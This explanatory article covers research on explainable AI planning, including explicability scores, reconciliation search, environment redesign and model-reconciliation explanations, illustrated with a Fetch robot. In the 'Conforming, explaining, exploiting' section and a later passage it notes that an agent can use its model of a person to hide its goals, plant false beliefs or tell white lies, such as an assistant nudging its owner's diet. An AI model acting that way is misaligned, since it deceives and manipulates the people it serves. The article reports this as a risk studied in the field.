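# Explainable human-AI interaction through mental models

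## What does it mean for an AI agent to model what a person expects of it?

Explainable human-AI interaction is the study of how AI agents can act, and explain their actions, in ways that make sense to the people around them. An agent here is any AI system, whether robot or software, that chooses and carries out actions. Much of the work comes from automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. The field starts from the idea that people judge an agent against what they already believe about it, so the agent needs some representation of those beliefs to make sense to them.

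The running example is the Fetch, a warehouse-style robot with a wheeled base, a torso that goes up and down, and an arm. Its design requires it to tuck the arm and lower the torso before it drives anywhere, because otherwise it may topple. To carry a block from one place to another, it picks up the block, tucks its arm (which also lowers the torso), moves, and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about the tucking expects only three steps (pick up, move, put down), so the tuck looks like a wasted motion. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the example with photographs, one of which shows a Fetch damaged in a fall, a possible result of acting on the mistaken belief.

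### Wrong plans and plans that look wrong

Writing the task down the way a planning program would helps us say exactly what the person has got wrong. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) defines a planning model as a list of five parts, M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is the set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the block is at location 1". A state is the set of facts true at some moment, and any fact missing from it counts as false. A is the set of actions, I is the starting state, G is the goal, and C is a function that gives every action a positive cost. The goal usually names a few facts, and the rest can be true or false.

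Each action *a* has a set of preconditions, pre(*a*), a set of facts it makes true, adds(*a*), and a set of facts it makes false, dels(*a*). The agent can carry out *a* in state *s* only if all the preconditions hold in *s*, that is, pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. The action removes the facts in dels(*a*) from *s* and then adds those in adds(*a*), so the new state is (*s* \ dels(*a*)) ∪ adds(*a*).

In the Fetch task, the block and the robot both start at location 1, and the robot's hand is empty. The only goal is for the block to be at location 2. The robot and the person agree on all of this but disagree about what two of the actions involve.

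| Action | In the robot's own model | In the person's model of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Needs the robot to be at the place it leaves, with arm tucked and torso lowered; puts it at the new place | Needs only that the robot is at the place it leaves; puts it at the new place |
| Tuck | Needs nothing; tucks the arm and lowers the torso | Needs nothing; tucks the arm |
| Crouch | Needs nothing; lowers the torso | The same |

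The robot's plan achieves the goal in its own model. After the robot picks up the block, the state contains neither "arm tucked" nor "torso lowered", so the robot cannot yet move. A single tuck action makes both true. The robot then moves and puts the block down.

A plan is *valid* in a model if carrying out its actions in order from the starting state leads to a state where the goal holds. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and a plan is *optimal* if no valid plan costs less. Here, every action costs 1. In the robot's own model, the four-step plan costs 4 and is an optimal way to get the block to location 2. The three-step plan is not valid there, because the move's preconditions are not met when the robot reaches it. In the person's model, the three-step plan is valid and optimal. The four-step plan is also valid there, but it is not optimal because it costs 4 rather than 3.

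The plan the person expects is wrong, in the sense that a robot that followed it could fall over. The robot's plan only looks wrong, because it is optimal in the robot's model but not in the person's. Proving that it is optimal in the robot's model would not help, since the person doesn't have that model. An agent can puzzle people even when it is right. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a toddler who makes an optimal chess move, which surprises us because it does not fit our model of toddlers. The person may also be mistaken about the agent's goal or the situation it is starting from, rather than its actions.

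Saying that a plan "only looks wrong" assumes that the agent's own model is correct. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights, or break the light bulbs, and if it has trouble getting around the room, breaking the bulbs may be the easiest plan. Someone who objects may well not know that the robot has trouble moving. But telling them would hardly settle the matter, because the robot's model leaves out something that people in the room care about. Chakraborti and colleagues allow that a person who hears an explanation may argue back, and that the robot's model may change as a result, but their formal definitions measure the person's model against the robot's.

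### Four models

The Fetch example needed two models, but the full framework has four. In its notation, the superscript identifies whom the model describes (R for the robot or agent, H for the human), and the subscript, if there is one, identifies who holds the model.

The agent plans with its own model, M^R. The person acts on a counterpart, M^H, which covers their own goals and abilities. Each also has a model of the other. The agent can use its model of the person, M_r^H, to anticipate what they will do, and so help or at least keep out of the way, for instance by not taking a tool they are about to need. The person's model of the agent is M_h^R, and by estimating it the agent can work out how its own behaviour will look to them. A Fetch robot that had only M_r^H might bring someone a block just when they wanted it, but still leave them wondering why it had folded its arm first.

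M^R and M^H are meant to be executable, meaning that the agent or the person can carry out the plans that are valid in them. Plans that are valid in M_h^R may not be executable. Sreedharan and colleagues describe M_h^R and M_r^H as models of expectation, which record what one party thinks the other can do and may include things the other cannot do. The three-step plan is valid in M_h^R but could topple the Fetch. The agent therefore cannot just plan with the person's model instead of its own. It has to look for plans that work in M^R and then evaluate them in M_h^R.

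The agent also never has M_h^R itself, which is in the person's head. It has only an estimate, which the book marks with a tilde over the M. Zhang and colleagues noted that the person's understanding of the agent is hidden, hard to convey, and may differ from the agent's own model to any degree, even in its form. Chakraborti and colleagues set this problem aside in 2017 by assuming that the agent had been given the person's model, written in the same planning language as its own. That is a reasonable starting point, but their results show what an agent could do with a correct estimate, not whether it can get one.

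They also assumed that the person is as good at planning as the planner. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), a survey of the field, lists limited inference ability and differing models as root causes of people's need for explanations. The assumption does no harm with four steps and a block, but with a plan of several hundred steps, a person might agree with the agent on every fact and still fail to see why the plan is the best one.

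*A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) adds more models to these four, including the agent's estimate of what people believe about themselves, which can differ from the agent's own view of them. For example, a robot may model a man as unable to lift a crate and also as believing that he can. Most of this research deals with people who only watch the agent, and in that case M^R and M_h^R are nearly the only models needed.

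People constantly model what others think and expect. Psychologists call this ability *theory of mind*, a term Premack and Woodruff coined in 1978 for predicting, explaining and interpreting what others do in terms of their mental states (Leslie, 1994). The classic check for it is the Sally-Anne test, which Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, adapted from an earlier puppet play by Wimmer and Perner. A child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in her basket and leave. While she is out, a second doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the child is asked where she will look for the marble. To answer "in the basket", the child has to keep track of where the marble is and, separately, where Sally thinks it is, then predict what Sally will do from her false belief. Children can do this by the age of about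 four.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the Fetch needs to go one level deeper than that. The person watching is wrong about the robot itself, rather than about an object like Sally's marble, so the robot has to represent a mistaken view of itself.

### Conforming, explaining, exploiting

Once an agent can tell that its plan will look wrong, it has two honest ways to respond. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) illustrates both with a search-and-rescue robot. The robot looks for injured people at a disaster site while a human commander directs the search from elsewhere. They start with the same map, but the robot then discovers that debris has blocked the shortest route, which the commander expects it to take.

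The robot can conform by clearing the debris and going the expected way. Or it can take the route that is now best and tell the commander that the other one is blocked, which changes the expectation. Researchers call this second course *model reconciliation*, since it corrects the parts of the person's model that make the plan look wrong. Conforming takes extra effort from the robot but leaves the commander's expectation as it is, while explaining takes some of the commander's attention. An agent can also mix the two, with a plan somewhat closer to what the person expects and a shorter explanation to cover the rest. Sometimes, though, conforming isn't a practical option. The Fetch would have to drive off with its arm out to conform, so it has to explain what it is doing if the person is to follow it.

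Third, an agent can exploit its estimate of M_h^R. It can use its predictions of what an observer will conclude from its actions to hide its goal, and its ability to correct a person's beliefs also lets it plant false ones. Kambhampati describes a personal assistant that tells its owner white lies to get the owner to eat more healthily. The assistant moves M_h^R towards something other than M^R. An agent searches for what to say in much the same way whichever model it is aiming at, so the mathematics alone does not prevent deception.

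Three words are often used for behaviour that people can understand without being told anything. They mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech, but *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes them. Behaviour is *explicable* if it is close to what the observer expects. It is *legible* if it shows the observer which of several possible goals the agent has (the later book widens this to which of several possible models). It is *predictable* if few ways of finishing the plan remain once the observer has seen the first few actions.

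Explicability and predictability don't always occur together. A robot crossing a grid to a known goal may have two equally short routes. Both are explicable because an observer would expect either, but the observer can't predict which one the robot will take until it commits to one. If the robot has an arm that sticks out and might hit a wall, it takes a detour the observer didn't expect. After the first step there may be only one way to continue, which would make the rest of the route predictable, though not explicable.

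### Where the approach came from

Most of this framework comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, particularly from two 2017 papers. Zhang and colleagues introduced explicability for task planning in a paper that had circulated since 2015 and appeared at a robotics conference in 2017. Chakraborti and colleagues turned to explanation. Earlier planners had explained their decisions in terms of their own model, which Chakraborti and colleagues call a "soliloquy". Such an explanation may be good enough for an engineer who is debugging the planner and knows how it works, but most people who deal with a robot don't have that knowledge.

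Kambhampati made the broader case for agents that take people's mental models into account in his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in February 2018. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati brought the research together in a 2022 book. They say that their own group's research drives the book, and most of the definitions come from that one laboratory. Legibility is an exception. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) traces it to 2013 work by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, which dealt with how robots move rather than which tasks they plan. The notation in the early papers can also differ from the book's. For example, the 2017 paper on explanation writes M^H for what the book calls M_h^R.

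The better-known kind of explainable AI explains a single classification. If a program labels a photograph as an Alaskan husky, the explanation highlights the regions of the image that weighed most in the decision. For a loan application, it might rank the applicant's income and debts by how much each one counted. Kambhampati calls the image highlights "pointing explanations", and he regards much of this work as a set of debugging tools. Pointing becomes unwieldy for a sequence of decisions, because the system would have to point at stretches of space and time. It would not do much for the person watching the Fetch either. Highlighting the arm in every frame of a video would show them only that the arm folds, which they had already noticed. The reason it folds is a precondition of the move action, which is not visible in any frame.

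## How can an agent act as people expect?

To act as a person expects, an agent needs a way to measure how far each plan it could carry out is from the plans that person has in mind. Sreedharan and colleagues use an *explicability score* for this. It relies on a set of plans that the person would expect, and on a distance function D, which takes two plans and returns a larger number the less alike they are. The score of the agent's plan π is

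E(π, M_h^R) ∝ max −D(π, π′, M_h^R),

where the maximum is over every plan π′ that the person expects. The minus sign turns the smallest distance into the highest score, so only the nearest expected plan matters. The definition leaves open how distance turns into a score, except that a greater distance has to give a lower one.

People rarely hand over a list of the plans they expect, so most of these methods assume that the expected plans are the optimal ones in M_h^R, the person's model of the agent. The agent then looks for a plan that is valid in its own model, and that is both cheap and close to the expected ones. Zhang and colleagues combine the two aims in a single sum, which the agent tries to make as small as possible:

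cost of the plan + α × distance from the expected plan.

At α = 0, the agent ignores an observer's expectations when it plans. As α increases, the agent accepts more extra steps for a plan that looks sensible to the observer. The mathematics doesn't determine what α should be, so someone has to decide how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid puzzling the observer.

### Comparing two plans

The book gives three ways to measure the distance between two plans. Researchers first used them to make planners produce varied plans. Each distance ranges from 0, for no difference, to 1.

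*Action distance* compares which actions the two plans contain, ignoring their order. If A(π) is the set of actions in plan π, then

D_A = 1 − |A(π) ∩ A(π′)| / |A(π) ∪ A(π′)|.

The Fetch's plan adds only an arm tuck to the plan the person expects, so the two share three of four actions and the distance between them is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. The robot can't reduce this distance, because it can't move with its arm untucked and adding other actions would increase the distance. The Fetch therefore tucks its arm whatever the value of α, and the person is still puzzled.

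*Causal-link distance* applies the same formula to the links between actions. An action is linked to the next one if it makes true a fact that the next one needs. In the Fetch's plan, tucking makes true two facts that the move needs (arm tucked and torso lowered), and moving puts the robot where it must be to put the block down. The expected plan has only the last of these three links, so the distance is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The unexpected tuck counts for much more here than when we compared only the lists of actions.

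*State-sequence distance* compares the situations that the plans pass through. For a plan of n steps and a shorter one of n′ steps,

D_S = (1/n) [d(s₁, s′₁) + … + d(s_n′, s′_n′) + n − n′].

Here s_k and s′_k are the sets of facts that are true after step k of each plan, and d is again 1 minus their overlap. Each leftover step in the longer plan counts as 1. Because the formula compares steps with the same number, an extra action near the start misaligns all later steps, even if the robot then does exactly what the person expected.

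Sometimes an agent's behavior is unexpected only because its actions are in the wrong order. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) describes a self-driving car that starts edging into the left lane and switches on its left indicator only afterward. Drivers expect the indicator first. The two plans contain the same actions, so the action distance between them is 0. The state-sequence distance does reflect the difference, because the indicator is off while the car is changing lanes.

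A simpler option is to compare costs. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) treats a plan as close to what the person expects if its cost in the person's model is about the same as that of the best plan in that model. This works only if the agent knows what costs the person has in mind, and if nothing else about the plan bothers them. Kulkarni and colleagues asked people to mark every action in a set of plans as explicable or not, and scored each plan by the fraction of its actions marked explicable. They then trained a regression model to predict that score from the three distances, so that people's judgements determined how much each distance mattered.

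### Reconciliation search

A planner can use these predicted scores to decide which partial plans to pursue. Kulkarni and colleagues call their method *reconciliation search*. It changes the plan and leaves the person's beliefs alone, so it is not a form of model reconciliation, despite its name. The search keeps an open list of states that it has reached but not yet explored, and proceeds as follows.

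1. Put the starting state on the open list.
2. Take from the list the state whose partial plan has the highest predicted explicability. The prediction compares the agent's actions so far with a way of reaching that state in the person's model.
3. If the goal holds in that state, save the plan that led there.
4. Work out every state that one more action could lead to. Add each new one to the list, provided the total cost stays within a preset limit. If the search has already explored a state, it goes back on the list only if it scores higher than the state before it.
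5. Return to step 2 until the list is empty, then give back all the saved plans.

A planner that only minimizes cost can often stop early, because adding an action never lowers a plan's cost. But an added action can raise or lower a plan's explicability score. Suppose a car turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. The score is 1 after the first two actions, since both make sense, but falls to 2/3 after the third. Another plan might score 0 after an odd first action, then rise to 1/2 and 2/3 after two sensible ones. A partial plan with a low score may therefore end up better than one that has already reached the goal, so the search has to continue after it finds its first solution. It can still be stopped at any point and return the best plan found so far.

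Kulkarni and colleagues tested the method on a simulated self-driving car and a real Fetch robot. For the car, they made 40 plans for 16 driving problems and showed them to 20 licensed drivers. Four drivers judged each plan, which gave 159 sets of judgements. The drivers also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave, and a modeller turned the majority answers into the person's model. For example, all 20 wanted the car to signal before changing lanes. The modeller left out two questions on which the drivers were split, so the person's model includes only views held by a clear majority. The best regression model accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores.

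The planner then produced its most explicable plan for each of 13 test problems, and 10 people judged it alongside the most efficient plan. The explicable plan scored higher on all 13. It was less efficient on seven of them and equally efficient on the other six. An agent can evidently sometimes act as people expect without losing efficiency, as when a car only has to signal before a lane change instead of after it.

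The Fetch robot delivered drinks and electronic devices on a tray. Its optimal plan was to carry a cup and a device together, while the explicable plan took them on separate trips. Nine people judged plans for eight problems and again preferred the explicable ones, though these were all less efficient by the robot's own model. The person's model came from an expert, who penalized carrying a cup with a device because a spill could ruin the device. Kulkarni and colleagues treat that risk as real. The robot's own model therefore seems to have been incomplete, and conforming to the person's model made up for it. An explicability score can't distinguish this from a case in which the person is mistaken, because it measures only the gap between two plans.

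### Learning which actions make sense

Reconciliation search needs the person's mental model written out as a planning model. Zhang and colleagues found a way to avoid this requirement. They assume that people make sense of a plan by working out which task each action serves.

In one example, a rover has to put a box into storage and observe two locations. A person watches one action at a time and labels each "collect", "store" or "observe" without knowing what comes next. The rover drives to a box and picks it up, which is clearly "collect". The person now expects it to go to the nearby storage area, but it drives off in another direction. Though unexpected, this move can still be labelled "observe" because it leads towards one of the locations. Then the rover returns to where it was. No label fits, so the action counts as inexplicable. The plan's explicability is the fraction of its actions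 that the person can label.

Once people have labelled enough plans, a program can learn to predict the labels. Zhang and colleagues used a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels each item in a sequence partly on the basis of its neighbours. Its inputs are a description of each action and the facts that are true afterwards. The agent can use the trained labeller to choose among finished plans or to guide the planning itself. In the second case, the planner sketches the rest of the plan from each possible next state by solving a simplified version of the task. It then labels the whole sequence and combines the resulting score with an estimate of the cost.

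They first tried this on simulated rovers, with a program standing in for the human labellers. The learned labeller was fairly rough, with predicted scores generally between 50% and 150% of the true ones, but it still steered the planner towards plans that scored higher. In one set of trials, the planner aimed for predictability and also became more explicable. Its plans were from under 1% to about 12% longer than an ordinary planner's.

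The test with people used a real robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy, which made them harder for the robot to lift. People couldn't tell the heavy blocks from the light ones by looking, but the robot could by their markers. In one case, the robot's easiest plan was to leave a heavy block in place and build on top of it, which took more moves than people thought necessary. The explicable plan was to lift the heavy block.

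The researchers trained the labeller on 23 problems that they had solved and labelled by hand, and they swapped the names of the blocks to produce about 15,000 training examples. They recruited 13 people on campus to watch videos of the robot solving eight new problems, once with the most efficient plan and once with the explicable one. The only label was "building tower", so in effect people said whether each action made sense. They also rated how comprehensible each plan was overall, from 1 to 10.

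| | Cheapest plan | Explicable plan |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that people could label | 77.8% | 97.3% |
| Average rating out of 10 | 6.92 | 9.65 |

The differences were statistically significant, and people's ratings broadly agreed with their labels, which suggests that counting labelled actions captures part of what makes a plan comprehensible. But the researchers only used test problems where the most efficient plan was likely to look odd. In the 23 training problems, the most efficient plan was also the most explicable in all but four cases. The gap in the table therefore doesn't show how often such a robot would puzzle people in ordinary work. The study also couldn't test Zhang and colleagues' hope that explicable plans would let people concentrate on their own tasks, because the participants had none.

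### Changing the environment instead

Changing the environment is sometimes easier than changing the agent's plan. In *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020) imagine a restaurant where a robot carries food from the kitchen to two booths. Customers expect it to pass between two tables, but it can't get through there and has to go around. The owner could put up barriers to show that the way between the tables is closed. This would change the customers' mental model, so they would expect the route the robot already takes.

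Barriers cost money, so the method weighs how inexplicable the robot's best plan still is, what the changes cost, and what the robot's plan costs. The plan's cost is included to rule out absurd designs, such as a cage that stops the robot from surprising anyone but also from serving food.

An outer search tries possible sets of changes, and an inner search finds the most explicable plan for each set. The inner search merges the agent's model and the person's model into one planning problem with two copies of every fact. An action is available only if its preconditions hold in both copies, and it changes both. If every action has a cost of 1 and distance depends only on cost, the shortest plan in the merged problem is also the most explicable, so an ordinary planner can find it.

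Barriers could go in six of the restaurant's passages, which makes 64 possible designs. Kulkarni and colleagues gave the cost of barriers a weight of 30, inexplicability a weight of 1 and the robot's own cost a weight of 0.25. For a single visit, no barrier was worth its cost, whether the robot was going to one set booth or might go to either. For ten visits, the algorithm chose a design with two barriers, after which the robot's detour was just what customers would expect.

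Ten visits don't count for ten times as much as one, because people get used to things. The method assumes that each time the robot repeats its detour, there is some chance that the customer no longer minds. It therefore multiplies the inexplicability of each further visit by a discount γ, here 0.9. Over T visits the total weight is

1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and T = 10, this comes to about 6.5. It can never go above 10, however often the customer comes back.

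The robot's effort isn't discounted, which matters if a change to the environment makes its job harder. Kulkarni and colleagues also used a standard test problem in which drivers deliver packages by truck. In the person's model, workers could load a truck wherever the driver was. The available changes required the driver to get out first, which is less surprising to the person but adds steps. The algorithm adopted such changes for a single delivery, but none for a run of 50. Over 50 deliveries, the inexplicability counts only about 9.9 times because it is discounted, but the robot has to take the extra steps all 50 times.

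Across 20 truck problems planned for a single run, the changes cut inexplicability by 29% and raised the cost of the robot's plans by about 8%. On a task with stacks of blocks, they cut inexplicability by 85% and raised the cost by about 10%. On a grid where the person wrongly expected diagonal moves, they cut inexplicability by 59% without raising the cost, because they only removed those moves from the person's model. Kulkarni and colleagues say that in practice such a change may just mean telling people about a rule, which makes it hard to distinguish from an explanation. They tested all of this with models of people that they had written themselves, so we don't yet know whether real customers lose interest at close to the assumed rate.

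The discount is also a crude picture of how people get used to a robot. A customer who has watched it go around the tables nine times has probably learned to expect it. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) deals with this learning more directly. Its agent starts with probabilities for the models the person might have and, when choosing a plan, allows for those beliefs to change.

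### When conforming is a bad idea

Conforming is attractive when explaining is difficult. A person in an emergency may have no attention to spare, and sometimes there is no way to get a message to them. But the methods above also show the limits of conforming. The delivery robot had to make extra trips, and the Fetch can't skip the tuck at all.

An expected plan can also be dangerous. The planner rejects the untucked move because the Fetch's own model rules it out, but a model may treat other risks only as costs. If α is large enough, an agent will then accept a risky plan because it looks normal. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, argue that explicable planning had not solved this problem, and they extend it to let a designer specify a safety bound. The bound is a hard limit rather than another term in the sum, so the agent can't exceed it to look more natural.

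The driving study shows how meeting people's expectations might make an agent less cautious. Drivers chose whether a car at a four-way stop should wait until the junction was clear, to be extra safe, or go when its turn came. According to the paper's text, they favoured taking turns, and the modeller wrote that into the person's model. But in the published tally, 15 of the 20 chose to wait. If the tally is right, the planner was optimising for less careful driving than the drivers had asked for, and its explicability score would not have revealed the mistake.

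More recent work applies these ideas to agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent has a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, instead of a plan fixed in advance. Gong and Zhang's *Explicable Policy Search* extends explicability to policies. Learning raises a safety problem because the agent has to try actions before it knows which are harmful. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) aims to produce explicable behaviour while keeping the risk low during and after learning. This answers the objection about safety, provided the designers know what counts as unsafe. For the robot that breaks light bulbs to darken a room, they would have to specify a limit that rules out breaking them.

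A safety bound doesn't correct the person's mistaken belief, though. When the tower-building robot lifts a heavy block because people expect it to, its behaviour makes sense to them and they go on thinking that all the blocks weigh the same. They will be just as puzzled the first time it can't lift a block. Kulkarni and colleagues, in their driving and delivery paper, mention that an agent could even deceive people by "conforming to or reinforcing wrong human expectations". The tower-building robot doesn't aim to deceive anyone, but the better it conforms, the less reason people have to suspect that some of the blocks are heavy.

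## How can an explanation correct a mistaken expectation?

Instead of lifting the heavy block, the tower-building robot could tell people that some of the blocks are heavy. Once they know this, the next odd-looking tower wouldn't puzzle them. Choosing what to tell them is hard, because a robot's planning model may contain hundreds of facts about actions and objects, and most of them wouldn't help explain a particular surprise.

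Chakraborti and colleagues argued in 2017 that an agent can't choose a good explanation by looking only at its own model. Suppose someone asks the Fetch robot why it tucked its arm before it moved. The robot could go through its plan and say what each action makes possible, and it might happen to include the fact the person lacks. But its own model doesn't show which fact that is, and in a plan of several hundred steps the person would have to find it themselves. The robot can identify the missing fact only by comparing its model with the person's.

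### The model reconciliation problem

To compare two planning models, we can break each one into short statements. A statement might give a fact that is true at the start, a fact that the goal includes, or the cost, a precondition or an effect of some action. The difference between the models is then every statement that appears in one but not in the other. For the Fetch there are three, all of them missing from the person's model:

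- Moving requires a tucked arm.
- Moving requires a lowered torso.
- Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

A correction either adds one statement from the agent's own model to the person's, or removes one that the agent's model doesn't contain. An explanation is a set of corrections, ℰ. The *model reconciliation problem* is to find an explanation after which the agent's plan, π\*, is optimal in the person's model as well as in its own:

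C(π\*, M_h^R + ℰ) = C\*(M_h^R + ℰ).

Sreedharan and colleagues define an explanation as a set of corrections to the person's model after which the agent's plan costs the same as the lowest-cost valid plan in that model. A plan that is not valid in the corrected model has infinite cost. The 2017 paper used a looser definition, which counted any set of corrections that narrows the gap between the two costs. Both definitions require every correction to agree with the agent's own model, since otherwise the agent could search for false corrections that justify its plan.

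Even when an agent's plan is better than the person expected, the agent may need to show that the plan is optimal, not just possible. Suppose a search-and-rescue commander thinks rubble has closed a corridor, so she expects a long detour. The robot tells her that the corridor is open, which makes its plan valid in her model. But she also wrongly believes that a side door off the corridor is unlocked, so she now wonders why the robot doesn't take the even shorter route through the door. Her mistake about the door didn't matter until the robot corrected her mistake about the corridor, because she had thought nobody could reach the door.

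An explanation can leave many mistakes uncorrected. Chakraborti and colleagues consider this an advantage, noting that doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors, and that schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. Similarly, if the commander is wrong about a staircase at the far end of the building, the robot needn't mention it.

### Four kinds of explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues use four properties to compare ways of deciding how much to explain. An explanation is *complete* if it makes the agent's plan optimal in the person's model. It is *concise* if it contains few corrections. It is *monotonic* if it stays complete whatever else the person later learns about the agent's model. *Computability* is how easily the agent can work out the explanation.

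A **plan patch explanation** gives every difference that concerns an action in the agent's plan. The agent can identify these directly, but some may be irrelevant, and the explanation may leave out the one that matters. If someone believed that the Fetch could throw the block to location 2, a plan patch would not correct this, because the robot's plan doesn't include throwing, and the person would still think a throw was the better idea. A plan patch also leaves out mistakes about the starting state, such as believing that a blocked corridor is clear.

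A **model patch explanation** lists every difference between the two models. It is always complete, and nothing the person learns later can invalidate it because no differences are left to correct, but it can be very long.

A **minimally complete explanation** is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in the person's model. A **minimally monotonic explanation** is the smallest such set that is also monotonic. The agent has to search to find either one.

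| Kind | Complete | Concise | Stable under later learning | Easy to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | Not always | Usually shorter than a model patch, but may include irrelevant corrections | Not always | Yes |
| Model patch | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimally complete | Yes | As short as a complete one can be | Not always | No |
| Minimally monotonic | Yes | As short as a stable one can be | Yes | No |

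### The Fetch in eight versions

With three differences, the person could accept any of eight sets of corrections, including none and all three, which is few enough to check by hand. The robot's own plan has four steps, with a tuck before the move from location 1 to location 2.

| What the person now accepts | Cheapest plan in the person's model | Is the robot's plan optimal there? |
|---|---|---|
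| Nothing new | 3 steps, with no tuck | No, it has a step too many |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | 4 steps, with a tuck | Yes |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | 4 steps, with a crouch | No, it is invalid |
| Tucking lowers the torso | 3 steps, with no tuck | No, it has a step too many |
| Moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | 5 steps, with a tuck and a crouch | No, it is invalid |
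| Moving requires a tucked arm; tucking lowers the torso | 4 steps, with a tuck | Yes |
| Moving requires a lowered torso; tucking lowers the torso | 4 steps, with either a tuck or a crouch | Yes |
| All three | 4 steps, with a tuck | Yes |

The minimally complete explanation contains only one correction, that moving requires a tucked arm. Once the person accepts it, they can't think of a better plan than the robot's. The plan patch and the model patch both contain all three corrections, because all three concern tucking or moving, and the robot's plan includes both actions.

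The one-correction explanation stops working if the person later learns, perhaps from the manual, that moving also requires a lowered torso. They still don't know that tucking the arm lowers it, so they expect the robot to tuck its arm and then crouch, which makes five steps. The robot's plan seemed to have an extra step before the explanation, but now it seems to be missing one. As far as the person can tell, the robot shouldn't be able to move without crouching, so they are puzzled again even though both things they learned are true.

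Chakraborti and colleagues use two corrections, that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso, so that the plan stays optimal whether or not the person learns about the arm. These don't include the single correction in the shorter explanation, so an agent can't always produce a stable explanation by adding to a shorter one.

The table shows another pair that fits the definition equally well but is better for the person standing next to the robot: moving requires a tucked arm, and tucking lowers the torso. With the published pair, the person still doesn't know that moving requires a tucked arm. They accept the robot's plan, but they also think that crouching and driving off with its arm out would be just as good. A Fetch that did this might fall over. The other pair rules out this plan. The definition only requires that no plan look better than the robot's, so it allows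 dangerous plans to look just as good.

Ties like this are common enough that agents need a way to break them. The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues cites research in which people valued some corrections more than others, even though they were theoretically equivalent. A designer can assign each correction a penalty, and the search below will then look for the set with the lowest total penalty instead of the smallest set, but someone still has to choose the penalties.

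### Searching over models

The agent finds an explanation by searching through versions of the person's model. Each step in this search corrects the model, whereas each step in ordinary planning is an action that leads from one state of the world to another. The search for a minimally complete explanation starts with the person's model as it is.

1. Put the person's model on a list, with no corrections.
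2. Take from the list a model with the fewest corrections.
3. Find the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. If the agent's plan is valid there and costs no more, return the corrections that led to the model.
4. Otherwise, make a new model for each difference that remains by correcting it, and add to the list any that the search has not yet examined.
5. Return to step 2.

The search tries smaller sets of corrections first, so no explanation is shorter than the first one it finds. It always finds one, because making every correction gives the person the same model as the agent, and the plan is optimal in that model.

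Step 3 makes this slow. The agent can easily check that its own plan is valid in a model, but to show that the plan is optimal, it must solve a whole planning problem to rule out a better one. It must do this for every model it examines, and *n* differences give 2ⁿ models. Chakraborti and colleagues save some time by first trying corrections that affect an action in the agent's plan or in the plan the person currently expects, because a single correction that affects neither plan can't change how the two compare.

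The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts from the agent's own model and undoes corrections to find the largest group of the person's mistakes that can stay uncorrected while the plan still looks optimal. The explanation corrects all the other mistakes. If a group of mistakes makes the plan look suboptimal, the search can skip every larger group that contains it.

With the Fetch, the person can safely be unaware that moving requires a tucked arm or that it requires a lowered torso, but not both. If they don't know that tucking lowers the torso, that mistake alone makes the plan fail, so the search skips the three larger groups that include it. It tests five models instead of eight and finds the two pairs from the table.

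### A cheaper test, and what it misses

The agent can save time by replacing the test for optimality with three checks that don't require it to find an optimal plan.

- Its plan is valid in the corrected model.
- Either the plan now costs less than it did in the person's original model, or the plan that the person expected no longer works.
- Every action in the plan makes true something that a later action or the goal needs, and nothing undoes it in between.

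An optimal plan always passes the third check, because if it contained an idle action, the agent could improve the plan by dropping it. For the Fetch, these checks lead to the same single correction as the full search. Once the person knows that moving requires a tucked arm, they can see that the three-step plan fails and why the robot tucks its arm.

The approximate explanation may be incomplete because the checks rule out only the plan the person expected. If the robot tells the commander that rubble has blocked the corridor she expected it to take, the explanation may pass all three checks even though another corridor still looks shorter to her than the robot's route.

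Chakraborti and colleagues tested these methods, without human participants, on four problems in each of three standard planning tasks: stacking blocks, driving a rover and delivering packages. They created each mistaken model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the planner's model.

The minimally complete explanations had one to five corrections, and the search took 12 to 127 seconds. In some tasks, both minimal kinds of explanation were about a fifth as long as the full difference. Trying the relevant corrections first cut the search time by up to two-thirds for stacking blocks but had almost no effect for the other tasks.

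Monotonic explanations usually took longer to find. In one rover problem, a single correction was enough for both a complete explanation and a monotonic one. Finding the complete explanation took 13 seconds, while finding the monotonic one took more than an hour because the search also had to show that no further correction could spoil the plan. The exception was package delivery, where the monotonic search finished first. Undoing a single correction there often spoiled the plan, so the search soon had nothing left to try.

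Chakraborti and colleagues say that the approximate explanations came close to the exact ones. For blocks and the rover, the two kinds were the same length and took about as long to find. In this small test, the approximation was much faster only in two of the package problems, where it took 36 seconds instead of 95 to 100. Those explanations must have been incomplete, because they had three corrections and the shortest complete explanation had five.

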